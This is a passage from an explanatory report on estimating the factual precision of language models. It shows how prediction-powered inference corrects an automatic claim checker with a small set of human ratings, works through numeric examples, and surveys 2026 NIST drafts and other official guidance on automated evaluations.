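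It makes sense to run the cheap benchmark tests on every version and reserve human checking for versions that developers plan to release or have already released. An automatic claim checker can then supplement the human ratings by assessing answers that people haven't rated.

### Correcting a checker with a few human ratings

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons of machine translation systems, where human ratings are also expensive. The same formula works for factual precision:

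estimate = λ × C + (H − λ × c)

Here C is the share of claims the checker accepts in a large sample that people haven't rated. In a smaller random sample from the same source, H is the share that people accept and c is the share that the checker accepts. The number λ sets how much weight the checker gets.

Suppose a checker reports 80% precision on 10,000 claims. On another 200 claims that people also rated, it reports 79% and they report 86%. With λ = 1, we add the checker's shortfall to its result on the large sample:

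80% + (86% − 79%) = 87%

On average over many samples, this gives the precision people would have found if they had rated everything, however biased the checker is. But it can be less exact than using the human ratings alone. Suppose that among the 200 claims, people accepted 22 that the checker rejected and rejected 8 that it accepted. The margin of error is then about ±5.3 points for the 87% and ±4.8 for the human figure of 86%. Each disagreement adds noise to the correction, and here that noise increases the margin of error by more than the large sample reduces it.

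Gao and colleagues give a formula for the best λ, which makes the estimate at least as exact as human ratings alone in theory. In this example it is about 0.42:

0.42 × 80% + (86% − 0.42 × 79%) = 86.4%

The margin falls to about ±4.2 points, which would otherwise take about 265 human ratings. When the automatic sample is much larger than the human one, the fraction of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the raters'. That correlation is 0.5 here, so the saving is about a quarter. A checker that agreed with people more closely would save much more. (These margins again assume that errors don't cluster in particular answers.)

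Any bias in the raters' judgments also biases the estimate. Suppose the raters accept every true claim and 40% of the false ones. A corrected precision of 87% then implies a true precision of (0.87 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 78%. The checker's original 80% would have been closer, because the true claims it rejected happened to offset the false claims it accepted. Evaluators therefore still need to test their raters with hidden claims.

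The human ratings also have to come from the model under test. When Godbole and Jia applied error rates from one model to others, the estimates often got worse. SimpleQA can't replace the checker in the formula either, because the formula needs verdicts on the same claims that people rate.

### Official guidance

Guidance that public bodies issued in 2026 covers parts of this problem. NIST invited comments until March on a draft, AI 800-2, about automated benchmark tests of language models. The agency wrote in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The draft's proposed practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes.

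A separate NIST report on statistics, AI 800-3 by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), is most relevant to claims about error rates. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report criticises evaluators for confusing accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general, and for using confidence intervals that don't match the quantity they want to estimate. It proposes a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and for inconsistent answers to the same question. This would better estimate how a language model would do on other questions like SimpleQA's, but it couldn't turn a SimpleQA score into an error rate for biographies.

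A third NIST draft, AI 200-2, may be more useful for judging whether a model is safe enough for a particular job. ANSI (2026), the US standards organisation, describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital could use the method to test a chatbot on its patients' questions and grade the errors by severity.

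Anthropic says it meets its obligations under the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice through a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, so the code is probably not mainly about everyday factual errors.

Evaluators still have to justify what they conclude from a score. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to design new evaluations or interpret results.
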